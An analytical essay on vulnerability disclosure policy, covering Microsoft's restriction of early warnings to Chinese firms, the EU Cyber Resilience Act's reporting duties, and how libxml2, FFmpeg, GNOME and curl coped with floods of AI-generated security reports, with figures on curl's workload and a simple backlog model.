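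The public evidence for a leak consists of dates. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, the security company that runs the contest, said that Microsoft had notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* compares these with Microsoft's date for the first attacks, which was also 7 July. The fix did prove incomplete, as the article suggests based on the early attacks, but that can't explain attacks that began before its release. The attackers also couldn't have worked backwards from a fix that nobody outside the early-warning group had seen.

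That leaves a leak from the programme, a leak from elsewhere, or rediscovery by the attackers. The Berlin demonstration made rediscovery more likely, because anyone who followed the contest knew from May to look for a serious flaw in SharePoint. The match on 7 July is limited evidence of a leak from the programme, because some members had known about the flaw for 13 days by then and many other dates in that fortnight would also have looked suspicious. Microsoft opened an investigation, but no case against any particular member became public.

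### The restriction of 2025

Microsoft changed the programme in July 2025, and the news came out on 20 August. The new limits apply to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy said in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members no longer receive proof-of-concept code. They instead get a general written description at the same time as the fixes, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Cuddy added that Microsoft knew members could abuse the information, and that it removes those who break their contracts, which forbid taking part in attacks.

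Microsoft's older remedy was to remove individual offenders, which requires knowing who they are. The new rule addresses the concern that Chinese law may require even an honest member to break its contract and give Microsoft's confidential information to a ministry. A member that received the SharePoint details on 24 June and reported them within two days would have informed MIIT by 26 June, 11 days before the first attack. The strength of this argument depends on whether the law requires Chinese security firms to report flaws in other companies' products, which was also in doubt with Log4j. On Duan and Xie's reading, a Chinese security firm has no duty to report flaws in SharePoint because Microsoft is the supplier. However, the treatment of Alibaba Cloud gave such a firm good reason to report them anyway.

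*Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, welcomed the change as a response to China's routine use of flaws in Microsoft products. But when Microsoft blamed Chinese groups in July, the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China opposes all cyberattacks and objected to accusations made without solid evidence.

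The change leaves customers of the restricted firms less protected. Before it, a hospital in Chengdu that ran Microsoft servers behind a Chinese company's firewall could expect protection on the day of the fix. Now the firewall maker starts work that day, at the same time as attackers, from a general description. It has lost a head start of about two weeks, which vendors protecting foreign hospitals keep. Nobody has published an estimate of the resulting harm. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, describes the arrangement as an attempt to reduce leaks while keeping the programme useful to defenders. It does that for most members, but leaves little of the programme for the Chinese firms.

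The restriction may also lead to fewer flaws being reported to Microsoft. Chinese researchers have been among the most productive finders of flaws in Western products, and the Atlantic Council found that companies reported far fewer flaws after the US put them under trade restrictions. Microsoft's step was much milder, but it gives Chinese firms one less reason to send the company what they find.

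### The European duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems to public authorities, more than a year before most of the Act applies. The Act covers almost any hardware or software on the EU market that connects to a device or network. *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) explains that manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect a product's security and any "actively exploited" vulnerability in their own products. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers therefore do not have to report a flaw found by a researcher or an AI system if no attacker is known to have used it.

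An antivirus firm in Munich that receives Microsoft's early warnings thus doesn't have to report them to the authorities, because SharePoint isn't its product. If Microsoft learned at noon on a Monday that attackers were using a SharePoint flaw, it would have to send the authorities an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a fuller notice by noon on Thursday. A final report would be due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

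The manufacturer files once, on the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that team normally passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale and, as needed, to the authorities that enforce product rules.

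| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Applies since | 1 September 2021 | 11 September 2026 |
| What triggers a report | A flaw in a supplier's product | A flaw that attackers are already using, or a severe incident |
| First deadline | 2 days | 24 hours |
| Later deadlines | No fixed number of days | 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or workaround for a flaw |
| First recipient | MIIT | A national response team and ENISA |
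| Passed on to | Police ministry, CNCERT/CC and its partners | Response teams of other EU countries, market authorities |
| Sources | Duan and Xie; Cary and Del Rosso | Ravia and Hammer; ENISA |

The event that triggers a reporting duty matters more as AI finds more flaws. When the duty begins at discovery, better scanning means the government is told about more unrepaired flaws, whereas reports to the European platform increase only as manufacturers notice more attacks.

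But any such store is a target. Moussouris warned in 2021 that if the US and its allies copied the Chinese rule, they would gather "an unprecedented treasure trove of unpatched bugs" for their adversaries to steal. Cary and Del Rosso add that a shared database would show foreign spies which of their operations the defenders had noticed. Both objections concerned broader schemes than Europe's, and both predate the American clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. The European store will be far smaller than the one Moussouris feared, but unusually valuable, because every flaw in it will already have worked in a real attack and some will have no fix.

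The Act reduces this danger in two ways. The 72-hour notice has to include only general information about the flaw and how attackers use it, and the full description is due after a remedy exists. A national team may also delay passing a report to other countries for security reasons, and the Commission has adopted separate rules on when teams may withhold notifications. A thief would find less in the European platform than in a database of complete technical reports. But a capable attacker can still learn from a general notice which product to examine, much as one could from the Berlin contest.

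It is uncertain whether the recipients can keep secrets. In September 2026 the EU's Court of Auditors reported that, at the time of its inspection, nobody was vetting the organisations that received EU cybersecurity money, and that sensitive information might reach governments outside the EU as a result. According to Muncaster (2026), in *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*, the auditors also said that national security laws and unclear roles keep European response teams from sharing enough with one another.

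The European system separates civilian defenders from spies and the Chinese system does not, but some democracies separate them less clearly than others. Canada passed a law in June 2026 that requires operators of critical systems to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). The reports go to the Communications Security Establishment, which is also Canada's signals intelligence agency. The law does not require anyone to report newly found flaws.

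The early European figures measure readiness, not the number of reports. A 2026 survey by OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation found that 66 per cent of software producers were unfamiliar with the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a larger share than the year before, according to Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026). Cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026) noted that the reporting platform was still not live on 29 June, less than three months before manufacturers had to use it. Ireland's national cyber security centre set up an emergency email address, but it will accept reports there only when ENISA has declared the platform offline, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Because so many producers are unaware of the duty to report, a low count in the first months would be weak evidence of how many flaws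 attackers are using.

The reporting duty only partly covers open-source projects. It applies to what the Act calls "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support projects for commercial use, but their obligations begin later than the manufacturers'. The duty does not apply to volunteers who don't make a business of their code. If attackers start using the flaw in the thumbnail library, the phone maker that ships the library must warn the authorities within 24 hours of finding out, but the two people who can write the fix do not have to report it.

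## Volunteer maintainers who turned embargoes down: libxml2, FFmpeg and GNOME

Volunteer maintainers object to being included in embargoes, whereas Joyent and other small cloud companies complained of being shut out of the one for Meltdown. Maintainers are told about almost every embargoed flaw in their code because somebody has to write the fix, and each embargo brings them private correspondence, a deadline and hours of unpaid work. In 2025 and 2026, the libxml2 project dropped embargoes altogether, GNOME shortened them, and FFmpeg attacked Google's reports in public but went on fixing the flaws.

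### One volunteer and several very large users

libxml2 reads files in XML, a common format for structured data. Daniel Veillard wrote it for GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, and released it in 2000. Apple built it into all its operating systems, and Google and Microsoft adopted it too. By 2025 a single volunteer, Nick Wellnhofer, looked after it.

Wellnhofer had once funded this work by finding flaws, with income from Google's rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser and from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that feeds programs malformed input until something breaks. When that income shrank he resigned, explaining in *Stepping down* (2021) that he saw no way to get even minimal funding. He returned in January 2022 after a donation from Google. Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, puts the project's total receipts at about $11,000, including that $10,000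 donation. The regular income appeared to be $50 a month from Airbnb, according to Herrera in *libxml2 author overwhelmed with security requests*, a message to PostgreSQL database developers.

On 8 May 2025 Wellnhofer announced that he would treat security reports like any other bug report. He would make them public at once and fix the bugs when he had time, with no deadlines. He spent "several hours each week" handling security reports, which he called unsustainable for an unpaid volunteer (Gooding, 2025, *libxml2 Maintainer Ends Embargoed Vulnerability Reports, Citing Unsustainable Burden*). He expected the change to make some companies nervous and hoped it would lead them to contribute more.

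Three reports from the security company Positive Technologies show what Wellnhofer was objecting to. In one, the researcher asked him for a CVE number, which libxml2 had no authority to assign, and for the date of the fix, but did not include a patch. Wellnhofer had already fixed about 100 similar bugs and did not consider them critical to security. Brockmeier observes that the researcher's company would get a discovery to advertise, leaving the maintainer with only more work.

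Wellnhofer also dismissed most of the secrecy around security flaws as "theater". He had tried to join OpenSSF and found that he would first have to join the Linux Foundation for at least $10,000 a year, nearly as much as libxml2 had ever received.

Michael Catanzaro, who then tracked security reports for GNOME, warned that attackers would exploit many of the flaws if Wellnhofer published them immediately. But he agreed that the wealthy companies using libxml2 should provide maintainers, and said that otherwise the flaws would reach their deadlines unfixed and become public anyway. That concession weakens his objection, because an embargo only postpones the exposure of a flaw that nobody has time to fix. Mike Dalessio, who contributes to other XML libraries and depends on libxml2, supported the new policy.

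Wellnhofer went further and argued that libxml2 had never been good enough for mainstream browsers or operating systems. Brockmeier doubts that companies were wrong to trust it, since the project once boasted on its website of passing more than 1,800 tests and promised to attend to bugs promptly, but accepts that they did little to maintain it afterwards.

Apple does publish the source code of its version of libxml2. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article compared it with the three-year-old release it was based on and found 448 kilobytes of differences, mostly unexplained. Many looked like security fixes, but most of these seemed to come from newer releases of libxml2, so the volunteers had already made them. A maintainer short of time would be unlikely to find any changes Apple had made itself among the rest.

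The developers of glibc, the basic C library on most Linux systems, also did not want to run a private system for security reports, but they chose a less drastic arrangement than refusing embargoes. *Embargo handling through distributions* (2025), a comment by a glibc developer, explains that they discussed most flaws in public, which led to quicker fixes, and asked the security teams of some Linux distributions to manage the rare embargo. This keeps secrecy for the flaws that need it and moves the administration to people who already do it, but it doesn't supply anyone to write the fixes.

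### What happened to the flaws

By 16 June 2025, libxml2 had made five flaws public under the new policy. In *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2*, Coopersmith (2025) listed a fix for only one. Three of the others were in a feature for checking documents against rules, which the project was considering removing. The fifth affected a command-line tool. Most of the flaws would most likely cause a crash.

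GNOME's *libxml2 2.14.5* (2025), the notes for the 10 July release, lists fixes for the remaining four. According to GCVE's *Libxml* (2025), one of them had become public on 11 June, so users waited 29 days for a corrected version. The notes credit two of the fixes to Michael Mann, an outside contributor. Wellnhofer had wanted this kind of help, though it did not visibly come from the companies he had criticised.

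It is less clear that publication made the fixes faster. GNOME's maintainers usually repair a privately reported flaw within one to three weeks if they repair it at all, which is no slower. Meanwhile, anyone could read the details for a month. The distributions also lost their usual advance notice. GCVE's record shows that Red Hat received a report of the flaw just after midnight on 12 June, after it was already public. The same record lists a Red Hat update from 2026, so some customers may have waited much longer than 29 days.

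Wellnhofer gave up a sister library, libxslt, in May 2025, leaving it without a maintainer. Finders soon reported three flaws in it under an ordinary embargo, with disclosure deadlines in July and August. A message on GNOME's forum, *Security issues in libxslt*, appealed for help, but one reader who followed the links to the reports got an error page because only GNOME developers could open them.

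On 11 July Coopersmith reported that two of the three flaws had become public and that neither had been fixed in the code. Project Zero had reported both, and engineers from Apple and Google had proposed patches, but libxslt had no maintainer to accept them. The embargo had hidden the flaws from attackers for a while, but it had also kept away at least one person who might have helped.

Wellnhofer still left libxml2 after he began handling security reports publicly. In September 2025 he announced in *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer* that he would fix only newly introduced bugs in the latest version, and only until the end of the year. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* reported that the project then carried a notice warning that it was unmaintained and had known security issues.

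Two new maintainers, Daniel Garcia Moreno and Iván Chavero, took over on 9 December and adopted a security policy the next day, which Chavero included in a message to PostgreSQL's developers. They again invite confidential reports, ending a seven-month experiment with immediate publication. Like Wellnhofer, they refuse to work to a deadline. They promise only a best effort, ask anyone worried about a flaw to send a patch, and tell people who report flaws not to press developers for fixes.

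### FFmpeg and Google's Big Sleep

FFmpeg is a set of tools for playing and converting video and audio. Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC player all use it, and volunteers write nearly all of it. In August 2025, Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* listed FFmpeg among the projects in which Big Sleep, an AI system built by Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero, had found flaws.

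FFmpeg's volunteers were already behind. That month, in a message to fellow developers titled *fuzzer and security issues*, Niedermayer (2025) counted 57 open issues in the queue from OSS-Fuzz. Of these, 17 were security flaws, several of which had fixes. The reports had helped to delay FFmpeg's next major version, 8.0. Most came from OSS-Fuzz, the older service, but Niedermayer noted that reports generated entirely by AI were now arriving too.

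FFmpeg's quarrel with Google became public at the end of October, over a flaw in the code that decodes video from *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 computer game. FFmpeg's volunteers fixed it, then called the report "CVE slop" on X. *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025) quotes their main complaint, that trillion-dollar corporations ran AI over "people's hobby code" and expected volunteers to repair it. Google had started a 90-day clock and sent no patch. Under its new policy, it had also announced within about a week that FFmpeg had received a report.

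A deadline works on a software company because the company can move staff to the problem and will lose customers if it doesn't. FFmpeg has few staff and no customers, so the pressure falls on whichever volunteers feel responsible. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), FFmpeg claimed that this sort of pressure had driven away one of its best engineers. Google relies on FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, so it stood to gain from the repairs.

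Google's defenders replied that the flaw existed whether or not Google reported it, and that attackers with similar AI tools would soon find it. They also argued that a project that so much of the internet depends on has duties like a vendor's, even if volunteers run it. The game's age does not make the flaw harmless, because an attacker might send a file in the old format to someone who has never played the game. Still, most of Google's reports to FFmpeg were about low- or medium-severity flaws, where the case for a strict deadline is weaker.

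The argument about attackers justifies telling FFmpeg quickly, but it doesn't explain why the finder should leave the repair to somebody else. Project Zero says it often suggests a patch and will work with maintainers on difficult ones, so the volunteers were asking for something Google's researchers already did in other cases.

### What Google changed

Willis introduced Google's early announcements in July 2025, before the quarrel, for both Big Sleep and Project Zero. Willis conceded that they could bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream users, but thought such vendors were a minority.

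By Google's reasoning, early notice makes sense for FFmpeg because it has many downstream users. But Project Zero had been concentrating on products such as chipsets and their drivers, whose makers can assign paid staff to a publicised report. The same announcement puts a volunteer project under public pressure without giving it any more capacity. Google kept the policy through the dispute, and Project Zero was still adding reports to its *Reporting Transparency* list in November 2026.

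Google partly addressed the complaint about patches on 29 July 2026, when Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would send fixes along with its reports of memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects. CodeMender, an AI system from Google DeepMind, looks for the cause of a crash and writes the patch. Automated tests then check that the patched code compiles, no longer crashes and still works as intended. During the trial period, a Google engineer also reviews each patch. Projects can opt out, and Google sends nothing to those that ban AI-written code.

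The announcement covers OSS-Fuzz but does not mention Big Sleep, whose reports had started the dispute. It acknowledges that many AI-generated patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save. A good patch saves a volunteer from writing the fix, but the volunteer must still read and accept it. Google has also struggled to keep up with incoming reports. In October 2026 it suspended the bounty programme for its open-source software after a sharp rise in AI submissions, according to *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

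### GNOME shortens the wait

By the summer of 2026, Catanzaro, who handled GNOME's security reports alone, faced the same pressure. GNOME (2026) published his changes on 20 July, cutting the maximum embargo from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August. The rule covers every report because reporters rarely admit to using AI and reports made without it had become unusual.

Catanzaro based the new limit on what he had seen since taking on the job in 2020. Almost every GNOME maintainer either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or never fixed it. Reports of unfixed flaws stayed secret until day 90, when Catanzaro published them and requested CVE numbers. Outsiders sometimes attempted a fix, but only after publication, so the long embargo mostly delayed the people who might have helped.

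If he is right, the change does users little harm. A flaw that a maintainer repairs in two weeks becomes public at the same time under either limit. If nobody repairs it, it becomes public 60 days sooner. Attackers could then exploit it earlier, but outside contributors could also fix it earlier, and administrators could switch off the affected feature. The net effect on users depends on how often outsiders step in, and the announcement includes no figures on that.

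Catanzaro rejected the Linux kernel's policy of immediately publishing reports that seem to be AI-generated. He thought it unkind to maintainers, who might feel they had to rush out a fix. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has made only some of its reports public.

Coopersmith (2026) reported the changes to Openwall's public security mailing list in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, and the responses were mixed. Sebastian Pipping (2026) hoped that other projects would not copy GNOME's 30-day period, because a maintainer may receive several reports at nearly the same time. Most GNOME fixes arrive within a month, but that is little evidence that a project with one maintainer and five reports could work as quickly.

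Pipping also criticised the rule for projects that ban AI-generated content. Catanzaro no longer forwards security reports to those projects, because nearly all would break their rules. He closes each report in GNOME's security tracker and tells the maintainers that it exists. But the maintainers cannot open confidential reports there, so they learn that their code has a flaw without learning what it is. Catanzaro acknowledged the problem and suggested giving all GNOME developers access.

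The debate soon turned to who was endangering users. In a message that Perez (2026) quotes, Eli Schwartz blamed the large companies behind the Linux Foundation, including the AI developers, for failing to support volunteers. Demi Marie Obenour, whom Bachmeyer (2026) quotes, argued that companies want a guarantee that someone will fix a flaw within a set time, and that no lone maintainer can give one, however well paid, because people need time off. Even a paid team might not be able to review all the fixes that now arrive.

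Obenour suggested that companies might have to maintain their own repaired copies until the project caught up. Bachmeyer accepted this as legitimate but distrusted outsiders who offer to rescue projects that seem neglected. Similar complaints about neglect had helped an attacker using the name "Jia Tan" become a co-maintainer of the compression software xz. Akrites, a response group backed by the Linux Foundation, prompted the same suspicion, although Wheeler (2026) pointed out that it would take over only packages with no active maintainer.

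Catanzaro also announced that he would stop tracking new reports on 1 November 2026, and at the time nobody had agreed to replace him. The job, which he called largely secretarial, consists of recording reports on a wiki page, noting fixes, publishing the reports at the deadline and requesting CVE numbers. Unless someone takes over, even a 30-day deadline will pass with nobody to publish the report.

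## curl: from false reports to too many true ones

GNOME shortened its embargoes based on one person's experience and published few figures with the decision. curl has better records. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it, has written for years about how many security reports it receives, how many are real and how long they take to check.

Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles use curl to transfer data, and Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Stenberg has worked on it full time since 2019, usually 50 hours a week, funded partly by companies that buy support contracts. About 1,400 people have contributed code, but Stenberg's slides from early 2026 list one full-time employee. Almost all the figures on curl's workload come from Stenberg, who sells support and would like more companies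 to buy it, but the project publishes security reports once it has dealt with them, so anyone can recount them.

### Invented reports

In April 2019 curl began paying for reports of real flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Stenberg (2026) explains in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that the money gave people a reason to spend time looking, and people who sent substantial reports had usually done some work first. By 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot for a flaw in curl and forward the answer. One report in the same slides named a function that does not exist, described a crash that does not happen, and offered an invented debugging session as proof. Such a report took the sender no effort but took the curl team a couple of hours to handle, according to RedMonk's interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*.

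In May 2025 Stenberg started asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and immediately banning people who submitted "slop" (careless AI output). In the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, he added that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI.

According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), curl's security team had seven members, and three or four of them worked on each report for 30 minutes to three hours per person, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Stenberg could lose three hours and still have time for other things, but some colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl and could spend all of it on a flaw that did not exist.

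Nine reports arrived in the last week of December 2025 and the team confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, a weekly email to the project. Some of the others took a long time to disprove. A month later, Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the payments would stop on 31 January, to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. By the end of February Stenberg had called the move a mistake, and in March curl went back to HackerOne but did not resume the payments.

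It is unclear whether ending the bounty worked. Fewer reports came in at first, though Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that some slop had already reached the new inbox. The invented reports almost disappeared in the spring, but AI models were improving at the same time. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Infosecurity Magazine that the same change happened across open-source projects in the spring of 2026, and he credited better models.

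### Competent reports

When curl reopened its HackerOne page, reports came in faster than ever and most of them were good. Stenberg (2026) reported in April, in *High-Quality Chaos*, that the rate was about double that of 2025, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. The team was confirming 15 to 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. By late May it was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

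In April Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in May he raised the estimate to at least 60. The June release fixed 18, four of medium and 14 of low severity, the most in any single curl update according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One had been in the code since 2001. The October release broke that record with 22, a number Stenberg (2026) had announced a week earlier in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

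Stenberg also asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon whether they saw the same trend. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, said yes, so curl is not an isolated case. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had not seen the trend had little reason to answer, so it cannot show how common the trend is.

### Why a good report takes longer to check

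The curl team can reject an invented report once someone looks for the function it describes and doesn't find it. With a competent report, the team has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out which release introduced the flaw and write an advisory, while corresponding with the reporter and each other. Stenberg wrote in his October slides that this takes "hours to days per issue" and that better reports take more time, although the fix itself is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

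If rejecting an invented report takes two hours and dealing with a real problem takes ten, a month with 30 reports requires 84 hours of work when three are real and 204 hours when 18 are. The hours are invented, but the second mix resembles curl's. About 43 per cent of the year's earlier reports described an ordinary bug, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Adding the 15 or 16 per cent that were vulnerabilities means that nearly six reports in ten identified something to repair.

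Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability takes up much of the time. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, recounts confirming a seventh vulnerability for the coming release one Friday in April, then deciding it was "just a bug". Many AI-assisted reports combine curl's options in an order that no real program is likely to use, and curl may then behave incorrectly without endangering anyone. The reports are also very long. Stenberg asks reporters to open with a short paragraph in their own words, partly because someone who can't write one probably doesn't understand the flaw.

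Checking findings costs far more than producing them, and the October slides quote an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, a security engineer would need 1,780 hours to check them, at a cost of about $128,000. That is about 9 cents to produce each finding and $36 to check it. Contrast Security sells security tools, so it gains from making the problem look expensive, but at curl each of the three or four people on a report would spend at least half an hour on it.

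### Five findings from Mythos

curl's best-known test of an AI finder came in May 2026. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected organisations, on the grounds that it was dangerously good at finding flaws. Stenberg signed up for access through the Linux Foundation, waited for weeks, and finally accepted an offer from someone who already had the model to scan curl and send the results. They arrived on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of code.

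The document listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that several members of the security team spent a number of hours on them. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. The fourth was an ordinary bug, and the fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity, which curl fixed in June. The scan also found about twenty other bugs with hardly any false alarms, so the model read the code accurately but was worse at judging which faults endanger users.

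Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, and saw no sign that it outperformed other AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, perhaps a dozen of them for vulnerabilities. The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos, as Stenberg partly acknowledges, because the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs. It also relies on a single scan of an unusually well-tested program.

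Later discoveries weakened the case that little was left to find. Researchers prompted by the Mythos result helped find the 18 flaws of the June release. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, to find a flaw that Stenberg ranked among curl's worst in a long time.

### When the queue outgrows the hours

OpenSSL, the encryption library that had the Heartbleed bug, has had a steeper rise in security reports than curl. In August 2026 its team told Infosecurity Magazine that it was receiving roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine. If each message takes three hours, a figure within curl's range but not one that OpenSSL has given, the monthly work rises from 27 hours, or a few evenings a week for one volunteer, to 210 hours, which is more than a full-time job.

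Some of those messages are enquiries, which take less time, and some are duplicates. OpenSSL (2026) credited three separate finders with one flaw that it fixed in August, which they had reported on 27 July, 1 August and 16 August. A duplicate takes little time to deal with once it is recognised, but someone has to read it first. The dates also matter for embargoes, because if two more people found the flaw within 20 days of the first report, an attacker could have found it too.

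If a team receives *a* reports a month, needs *h* hours for each and has *C* hours a month to give, it can finish *C*/*h* reports a month. If *a* is larger than that, the backlog after *t* months is (*a* − *C*/*h*) × *t*. It grows without limit, because a longer queue doesn't stop finders from sending reports or give the maintainers more hours.

If OpenSSL's team found 120 hours a month, more than four times what the old inbox needed, it would finish 40 of the 70 messages and carry 30 over. After a year the backlog would be 360 messages. The wait matters more to users. A report that arrived after four months would have 120 others ahead of it, which would take three months to clear, so a 90-day deadline would run out at about the time someone first read the report. With a 30-day deadline, this would happen to reports that arrived after only about 40 days.

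Even a team with exactly enough hours can fall behind, because reports come in bursts and some take days. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a team that is busy for a fraction *ρ* of its time has on average *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) reports on hand. That is four reports if the team is busy 80 per cent of the time and 19 if it is busy 95 per cent.

curl seems to be close to this limit. One report a day is about 30 a month, and a 50-hour week gives Stenberg about 217 hours a month. If he worked alone and did nothing else, he would have a little over seven hours for each report. Colleagues share the work, but in May he was spending almost all his days on it. He wrote that the team had to handle reports about as fast as they arrived or see the backlog grow.

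The surge in reports may not last. A maintainer who commented on Stenberg's April post argued that the tools were clearing out a long tail of old, unimportant bugs, and that projects might get fewer reports afterwards. Stenberg also expects reports to slow eventually, although the tools are still improving and every new feature can bring new flaws. Even if OpenSSL's inbox fell back to nine messages a month after that first year, the same team would need almost another year to clear the backlog of 360.

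The curl team need not handle reports in the order they arrive. Stenberg says that the team could quickly place over 90 per cent of recent submissions below high severity, so a rough first sort takes little time. This sorting allowed the team to confirm, within hours, the flaw that Tong reported. But someone still has to open every report to find the urgent ones.

### A month off, then public reports

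According to the formula, curl can keep up if it gets fewer reports, spends fewer hours on each, or has more hours in total. It has had the least success in adding hours. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to pay for support, and admits he is somewhat jealous of projects that got funding after shipping a terrible flaw.

curl stopped accepting security reports for all of July 2026. One came by email anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. Because curl assigns its own CVE numbers, CVE rules require it to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg said another body could assign numbers in an emergency, and no emergency arose. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected. Paying customers kept their support during the break, which might have led other companies to sign up, but none did.

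Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from it. He also expected a rush of delayed reports. A pause reduces the total work only if some finders never come back to report their flaws. The September release fixed nine flaws in curl and the October release fixed 22, which is consistent with the pause having only delayed reports, though better scanning tools would produce the same pattern.

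The next change dealt with the time the core team spends on each report. On 20 October Stenberg announced that, from 26 October, reporters must file low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues. High and critical ones stay private on HackerOne, and a reporter who is unsure can ask there first. Stenberg said the "current avalanche" was the only reason for the change, and that all the key maintainers were near their limit.

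Publishing a report lets outsiders debate its severity, propose fixes and help with advisories, though Stenberg admits it does not make the report quicker to deal with. He had also noticed that whenever curl announced a batch of fixes, researchers ran them through AI models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code. If they did so before the release, curl could correct those mistakes in the same version. Linux distributions could also see fixes coming earlier.

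Attackers can read GitHub too. Stenberg accepts that they get "a slightly longer window" in which to exploit a flaw, and for that reason confines the rule to less serious flaws. The window may be more than slightly longer, because curl normally releases every eight weeks, and an issue filed early in that period can stay public for most of it before ordinary users can install a corrected version. curl also sends the full details to the CVE catalogue only on release day, so a hospital whose staff follow the catalogue could hear of the flaw weeks after anyone who watches curl's issue list, including attackers.

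Stenberg is less worried that someone will post a severe flaw in public by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found. He considered refusing all low-severity reports, but reporters could appeal through the CVE system, and another organisation could assign a CVE number if curl wouldn't. The project has instead raised its standard for what counts as low severity, and tries to turn away flaws that harm no real user.

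curl still uses an embargo for serious flaws. After Tong's report on 15 September, it brought its next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, and planned to give early notice to the private mailing list for Linux distributions and to its own paying customers. The distributors are told early because they ship the fix. Neither standard of fairness covers early notice for paying customers, although their money also funds some of the hours maintainers spend writing fixes. A hospital can buy early notice from curl, an option Joyent did not have with Meltdown.

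### Forty-five reports in one email

The new rule had its first large test ten days after it took effect. A curl maintainer, Max Dymond, had enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, which by then was sending some projects, at their request, reports that no person had checked. On 5 November, Anthropic sent an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of low severity and one of medium, and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg filed the 45 vulnerabilities as separate public issues over several days to soften the effect on the team.

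VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reported on 9 November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that curl had published 34 of the reports. The curl team had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged nine. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced those numbers to a LinkedIn post by Stenberg but could not view it. Stenberg's own account of 18 November covers all 45 reports and replaces the earlier numbers.

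| | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, 9 November | OSS Scanner, 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports counted | 5 | 34 | 45 |
| Confirmed, low severity | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rejected as vulnerabilities | 4 | 19 | 40 |
| Of those, ordinary bugs | 1 | not given | 36 |
| Not yet judged | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Source | Stenberg | VulnCheck | Stenberg |

Confirmations fell from six to five between the two November counts. The team may have changed its mind about one, as it had in April. Or the earlier count may have included someone else's report, since a few other reports arrived over the same few days.

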